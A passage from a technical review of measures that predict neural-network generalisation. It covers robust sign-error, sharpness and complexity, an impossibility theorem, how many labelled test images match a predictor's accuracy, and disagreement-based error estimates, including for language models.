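Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averaging a measure's results hides its failures. They argued that a theory of generalisation should work under all the conditions it covers, so they judged each measure by its worst result. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different depths, widths, learning rates and numbers of training images. They then compared pairs of configurations that differ in one respect, such as depth 2 and depth 3, and called each pair an environment. Ten random seeds for each configuration give 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error is the share of these pairs in which the measure and the generalisation gap change in opposite directions. They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise.

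A measure's robust sign-error is its largest sign-error over all environments. A measure that is right on every pair in 95 environments and wrong on every pair in five others has an average sign-error of 5% but a robust sign-error of 100%. Dziugaite and colleagues scored 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs, and all 24 had a robust sign-error of 100%.

That standard is severe, because one bad environment among thousands is enough to fail a measure. The results for each kind of change are more useful:

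- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more data. The product of the Frobenius norms sometimes grew with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did best. In the 2019 study sharpness had done far better than norms on this axis.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. A flatness measure that allows for the size of the weights often worked when depth rose from 3 to 4, but failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.
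- **Width.** Every measure had a robust sign-error close to 100%. Width had little effect on the gap, though, and only 328 of 4,000 environments had a difference larger than the noise.

On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly robust across 90% of the environments. The disagreement over the learning rate may come from differences between the collections of networks. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout, none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did, and the ranges of settings were different. A measure's success when one setting varies thus seems to depend on how the researchers fixed the others.

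### Changing the optimiser

A measure can predict the gap without causing it, as long as the training method stays the same. Dziugaite and colleagues explain this with the support vector machine, which picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. A short vector therefore means a wide margin, and the bound on the test error grows with the vector's length. But multiplying the vector by 10 after training doesn't change any predicted label, so length predicts error only because the training rule ties it to the margin.

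In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, using three optimiser settings. With SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training set and fell steadily as the set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and had no steady trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the set grew. The test error hardly differed between the three settings. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training images, drifting down with SGD and up with Adam.

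The measure that combines the weight norm with average-case sharpness was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it had nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test errors are far apart. Zhang and Louis found a bound that orders the three datasets correctly. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it can't distinguish between two training runs that share both.

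### Sharpness in larger networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks, comparing only those with the same architecture, which should make prediction easier. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, most of them adapted to ImageNet with different settings. The sharper versions did better on unusual images such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation was at most 0.04, although their errors on one test set ranged from 45% to 95%.

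Large networks often don't fit all their training data, so their test error can't substitute for the gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore returned to CIFAR-10, trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks had clearly higher test errors. When the researchers pooled the groups, the rank correlation τ between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the class scores. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups.

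Sharpness mostly followed the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter solutions. Sharpness therefore helps predict generalisation for ResNets trained from scratch, where a high learning rate often improves it. For CLIP, a high learning rate damages the features learned earlier, so the flatter networks did worse on unusual images.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, 2025) adds a case without any such confounder. On an artificial two-class problem, tightening the decision boundary increased sharpness even when the networks generalised perfectly. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) still defends flatness, but with a different statistic, a soft rank of the loss's second derivatives (roughly, the number of directions in which the loss curves noticeably). The paper shows that this statistic reliably estimates the gap if the network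 is not too overconfident.

### Sharpness and complexity together

PAC-Bayes theory suggests why sharpness alone might not be enough. It replaces the trained network with a cloud $Q$ of networks whose weights scatter around the trained weights $\mathbf w$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and compares $Q$ with a cloud $P$ chosen before training, here centred on zero. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $m$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

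$$L_{\text{new}}(Q)\le L_{\text{train}}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The cloud's training loss stays low only if the loss is flat around $\mathbf w$, and the second term grows with $\lVert\mathbf w\rVert/\sigma$. With a norm of 50 and 50,000 images, the second term is about 0.22 if the network tolerates $\sigma=0.5$. If it tolerates only $\sigma=0.1$, the term is 1.12, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

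The 2019 study combined sharpness and the weight norm in one formula, with modest results. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, measured sharpness and complexity separately. They compared pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted a pair as a contradiction if that network had the larger generalisation gap. They also fitted a linear regression on the two numbers. For complexity they tried the weight norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and a "function norm", the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of images.

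The table gives the contradiction rate and R² with average-case sharpness, measured with random noise of half of each weight's size.

| Networks | With function norm | With weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% / 0.95 | 3.0% / 0.98 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 9.4% / 0.82 | 7.0% / 0.78 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 31.3% / 0.32 | 40.0% / 0.01 |
| Four CIFAR-10 architectures pooled | 2.1% / 0.88 | 29.9% / 0.17 |
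| The same four with two optimisers | 6.6% / 0.32 | 27.0% / 0.14 |
| Six architectures on two datasets | 2.7% / 0.87 | 30.7% / 0.04 |

The size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness strongly affects the results. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, pairing sharpness with the weight norm gave a contradiction rate of 49.5% when sharpness was the curvature at the minimum, and 3.4% when it was measured with the larger noise. This may explain part of the disagreement among earlier studies. The function norm also holds up much better under pooling than the weight norm, which is rare among measures in this field. No pair of measures worked for the WideResNet without batch normalisation, where the lowest contradiction rate was 27.7%.

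The contradiction rate should be read with caution because it skips every pair in which sharpness and complexity disagree, and those are the hard ones. For ResNet-18, the path norm alone had an R² of 0.90, so sharpness adds less than a rate of 1.5% suggests. The networks also differ in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and the analysis doesn't hold any of these fixed.

The third reason is that Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, not as a difference in accuracy. Suppose a network gives a wrong class a score 2 higher than the right class, and all other classes score far lower. Its loss on that image is $\ln(1+e^2)=2.1$. If all the scores become five times larger, the loss rises to 10 and the function norm rises fivefold, but no predicted label changes. The function norm may therefore reflect overconfidence as much as mistakes.

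### A limit on every estimate

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no measure can be accurate for every dataset and every training algorithm. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error in all these cases, and they study estimators, which are functions $\mathcal E(h,S)$ of a trained network $h$ and its training set $S$. Suppose an architecture can produce any labelling of some set of $d$ inputs, and the training set has $n\le d/2$ examples. Then for any estimator there are many combinations of algorithm and true labelling for which it misses the true error by about

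$$\frac{d-n}{4d}\ge\frac18 .$$

The argument rests on two situations that an estimator cannot tell apart. In both, 500 of 1,000 images are in the training set, and the network labels those 500 correctly and labels each of the others cat or dog. In the first situation, the algorithm always outputs this network, and its labels for the other 500 happen to be correct too, so its error over all the images is 0. In the second, the true labels of the other 500 are coin flips, so the network gets about 250 of them wrong, an error of about 0.25. The estimator receives the same network and training set in both situations, so it must return the same number. The best single choice is 0.125, which is off by about 0.125 in each.

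Telling the estimator which algorithm produced the network gives only limited help, even when the algorithm, like those used in practice, does not have the right answer built in. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns some functions well from few examples, no estimator can be reliable for it on all the others.

Their example is parity functions, which output whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a learned parity is either perfect or no better than chance. With fewer examples than bits, several parities fit the data. An algorithm that favours some of them is perfect when the true parity is one it favours, but it can return the same answer when the true parity is another that fits the same examples. Even someone who knows the algorithm can't tell the two cases apart. For deterministic algorithms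 of this kind with at least six examples, any estimate is off by 0.25 or more with probability at least 0.32.

Gastpar and colleagues accept that researchers can disagree about how many published bounds the result covers and whether uniform tightness matters. The first theorem allows labels unrelated to the images, whereas real photographs and their labels are closely related. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should state which data or algorithms it is meant for.

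The theorem also applies to fitted predictors, although they are not bounds. Once its coefficients are fixed, a regression on margins is a function of the network and its training set, which is all that the definition of an estimator requires. A regression on weight statistics also qualifies, although it ignores the training set. Neither can be accurate for all data and training algorithms. An R² of 0.9 on DEMOGEN is still possible because the coefficients are fitted to other networks with known gaps, trained in similar ways on the same datasets. Fitting to those networks builds in the assumptions about data and algorithm that the theorem shows to be necessary, and a new dataset or optimiser can make those assumptions false. The limit does not apply to estimates that use labelled images held out of training, since these images give direct information about the true labels outside the training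 set.

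## How do the approaches compare with each other and with a small labelled test set?

Most studies compare a new measure with older bounds or with variants of itself. Ballester and colleagues made the one direct comparison between topological measures and the three leading entries of the 2020 competition. They fitted a straight line from each entry's measure to the generalisation gap, using the same two groups of public networks and the same splits as for their own regressions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of R² over ten fits.

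| Predictor | Inputs | Task 1 (CIFAR-10) | Task 2 (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology, best version for each task | 16 / 4 | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.93 ± 0.01 |
| Winner (team Interpex) | 1 | −0.05 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| Runner-up (Always Generalize) | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| Third place (BrAIn) | 1 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

No entry beats topology on both tasks. But the first row combines two regressions, each picked from 33, and the four-input regression that does best on SVHN scores below the third-placed entry on CIFAR-10. The results of Ballester and colleagues' significance tests also depend on which regression is used. On SVHN, the four-input regression is significantly better than the runner-up and the third-placed entry, while the 16-input regression is not significantly different from any of the top three entries. On CIFAR-10, both regressions are significantly better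 than the winner and significantly worse than the runner-up. None of these tests corrects for the choice among 33 regressions.

The rival measures were fitted less flexibly. Each was the only input to a linear fit, while the topological regressions could also use squares and logarithms of their inputs. The entrants had designed their measures only to rank networks, so a measure that orders the gaps perfectly but along a curve would still get a lower R². Every fit stays within one task, so the comparison doesn't test whether any predictor works on a new dataset or architecture. The competition did test its entrants this way, and the runner-up, which looks strongest here, lost three-quarters of its leaderboard score on the hidden tasks. Nobody seems to have run the topological predictor on those tasks.

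No study appears to measure hidden margins, weight statistics and topological summaries on the same networks. The 2019 study of about 40 measures covers output margins and weight norms but not topology. *Input margins can predict generalization too* compares margins with the winning entry on all eight tasks, but leaves out topology and weight statistics. The most recent attempt, *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), compares 1,090 topological numbers computed from the weights with 94 simpler ones, such as distances between neurons' weights and the training loss, but includes no margins.

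Mouton's regression on hidden margins can be compared indirectly with topology because it used the same two groups of networks. Its R² was 0.93 on both, so margins match topology on SVHN and do much better on CIFAR-10. The comparison slightly favours margins, since Mouton fitted on two-thirds of the networks instead of half and chose the statistics after seeing the results.

### What each approach needs

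The choice of approach often depends more on what someone has available than on the scores. The table leaves out the network because every approach needs it.

| Approach | Also needs | Predicts | Main computation | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden margins with a regression | Training images; networks with known gaps | Size of the gap | One forward and one backward pass per image | R² of 0.34 to 0.56 on unseen spiral datasets |
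| Constrained input margins | Training images | Order | 1 to 2 minutes on a GPU | CMI score of 27 on the hidden tasks |
| Competition winner | A small share of the training images | Order | Forward passes on mixup and ordinary images | CMI score of 23 on the hidden tasks |
| Weight statistics with boosted trees | Thousands of networks with known accuracy | Test accuracy | 56 statistics of the weights | τ of 0.60 to 0.80 on a new dataset, 0.28 to 0.59 on residual networks |
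| Norms and α of one network | Nothing | Order of test accuracy | Eigenvalues of each layer | Order can reverse between depths or model families |
| Topology of activations | Training images; networks with known gaps | Size of the gap | 5 minutes 15 seconds for VGG16 on one processor | Mean error rises from 7.2 to 10.5 points on a new dataset |
| Neural persistence | Nothing | When to stop training | One spanning tree per layer | Girrbach and colleagues found little beyond the variance of the weights |
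| Measures of the training path | Training data and thousands of recorded steps | Order | Further training, then distances between steps | Andreeva and colleagues found correlations on transformers and graph networks, but held nothing out |
| Generated images | A generator trained on the training images | Test accuracy | Training one generator per dataset | Works across architectures, fails on two small datasets |

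Few papers publish computing times, and the two in the table were measured on different hardware. Constrained margins could probably be computed faster still, since 500 to 1,000 images per network gave nearly the same rankings as 5,000 on most tasks.

Fitted predictors need a collection of trained networks, and training it takes more computation than any other step. Jiang and colleagues trained each of their 216 convolutional networks for 380 passes through CIFAR-10, a total of 82,080 passes before they could fit one regression. Measuring the networks' gaps also requires labelled test images. If the new network uses the same dataset as the collection, those images could be used to measure its accuracy directly. A fitted predictor saves labels only when it transfers to a new dataset, and the evidence for fitted predictors is weakest in that case.

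### How many labelled images would do as well?

Suppose a network's true accuracy is $p$ and we test it on $n$ random labelled images. The measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a network's accuracy is 70%, an estimate of it from 20 labelled images has a standard error of √(0.21/20) = 0.102, or 10.2 percentage points. Corneanu and colleagues report mean absolute error for their topological predictor. When errors are roughly bell-shaped, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard error, or 8.2 points for 20 images (the exact binomial calculation gives 8.05). Their predictor's mean absolute error on object recognition was 8.45 points, so 20 labelled images do slightly better.

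The assumed accuracy makes little difference, because even at 50% accuracy, where sampling error is largest, 23 labelled images are enough to match the prediction error. At 70% accuracy, about 55 images match the error for ResNet-18, the architecture with the smallest error (4.92 points), and 12 match the average error on an unseen dataset (10.5 points).

Corneanu and colleagues' claim to match the accuracy of a labelled test set therefore holds only for a tiny test set. With 10,000 labelled images, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, the mean error in estimating the accuracy of a 70%-accurate network is 0.37 points, 23 times smaller than theirs. The lower end of their error range, 4.60, comes from labelling the pixels of photographs and measures overlap between regions instead of accuracy, so it doesn't support the claim. Their better argument for doing without a test set is that developers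 overfit to test images they can see, but they also advise anyone with access to a hidden test set to use it.

Matching the margin predictor takes more labelled images. Its mean squared errors are 0.0015, 0.0004 and 0.0016 for the three groups of networks. Setting $p(1-p)/n$, the variance of an accuracy estimate from $n$ test images, equal to the squared error gives the equivalent test set size. For the convolutional networks, whose accuracies centre on about 75%, this is 0.1875/0.0015 = 125 images.

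These printed errors can't be right, though. Within one group of networks, the squared error must be proportional to 1 − R². On the convolutional networks, 1 − R² (adjusted) is eleven times as large for the predictor based on the large-margin loss as for the full predictor (0.65 against 0.06), but the printed error is only 3.5 times as large. That is close to the square root of 11, so the column probably holds some form of root-mean-square error. The figure for the CIFAR-10 residual networks is also too large for its R², because it implies a typical error of 2 points when the range of gaps in that group limits it to 1.6.

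A rougher estimate uses the 10-fold R² instead. If the gaps are spread evenly over their range, their standard deviation is the range divided by √12. For the convolutional networks this is 34/√12 = 9.8 points, and an R² of 0.90 leaves a typical error of 9.8 × √0.10 = 3.1 points. A labelled test set of 0.1875/0.031² = 195 images would have the same typical error. The last column repeats the calculation for a predictor that always guesses the average gap.

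| Networks | Assumed accuracy | Images, from printed error | Images, from R² | Images, guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 125 | 195 | 19 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 264 | about 1,200 | 225 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 43% | 153 | 134 | 5 |

The figure of 1,200 images for the CIFAR-10 residual networks is high partly because the gaps in that collection differ so little that guessing their average is already as accurate as testing on 225 labelled images. All of these counts also assume that the new network resembles the ones used to fit the predictor. In Yak and colleagues' spiral experiment, the best margin predictor had a mean error of 5.6 percentage points on unseen datasets, which a test set of about 50 labelled points would match.

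A small labelled set is least useful for ranking networks of nearly equal accuracy. With 100 labelled images, the standard error at 92% accuracy is 2.7 points, almost as large as the range of accuracies among the competition's Fashion-MNIST networks. Reducing it to half a point takes about 3,000 images. Testing every network on the same images helps, because the networks then share part of the sampling error. But most generalisation measures also did badly on the Fashion-MNIST networks.

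### Two copies and unlabelled images

When unlabelled images are plentiful but labels are missing, test error can be estimated from how often two trained networks disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same data with different random seeds, then counted how often the two copies gave different labels to new images. If both copies have a test error of 10%, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, but in their experiments it was close to the test error.

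The experiments on disagreement between two trained copies of a network covered variants of residual, convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. R² and Kendall's τ between disagreement and test error were generally above 0.85, but fell to about 0.7 and 0.6 among networks that all used data augmentation, or all did without it. For copies trained on the same images, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so disagreement tends to underestimate the error. The method needs no regression or access to the weights, but it needs a second training run, which rules it out for most downloaded networks.

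Calibration explains why the disagreement between trained copies of a network can match their test error. For example, we could train many copies and collect all the images that 90% of them call a cat and 10% call a dog. Two random copies disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the copies are well calibrated as a group, 90% of these images are cats and 10% are dogs, so a random copy is also wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If only 80% are cats and the rest are dogs, the error rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, but the disagreement stays at 0.18.

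*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters most, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels. Poor calibration can make the accuracy estimate wrong without always spoiling the ranking. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of predictions on data unlike the training data, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.926 on one image set and 0.979 on another, although the networks were badly calibrated on both.

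Estimating the accuracy itself on such data remains difficult. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, compared several methods that use unlabelled images from the new source. Methods based on the network's own confidence had mean errors of 6.6 to 10.9 points and overestimated accuracy in at least 71% of cases. At 70% accuracy, about 30 labelled images from the new source would match the best of them. Mishra and Liu's own method trains a second classifier to agree with the network on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new, which gives a cautious lower limit on accuracy. The limit held in 93% of cases but was 11.9 points from the true accuracy on average. (These figures leave out networks trained specifically to ignore differences between the two sources.)

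Researchers now use similar signals for language models. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), an answer from one model is suspect if a second model assigns its words low probability. This method can miss mistakes that both models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question from the HELM benchmark wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that a model can also repeat one wrong answer across every altered version of a financial question, which no signal based on agreement can detect.

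Some of these shared errors can be detected without labels, using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. If two models both accept both statements in a pair, they share an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used this check to prove that at least 2% to 11% of the statements both models accepted were false, depending on the dataset. Measured with labels, the actual share was 8% to 37%.
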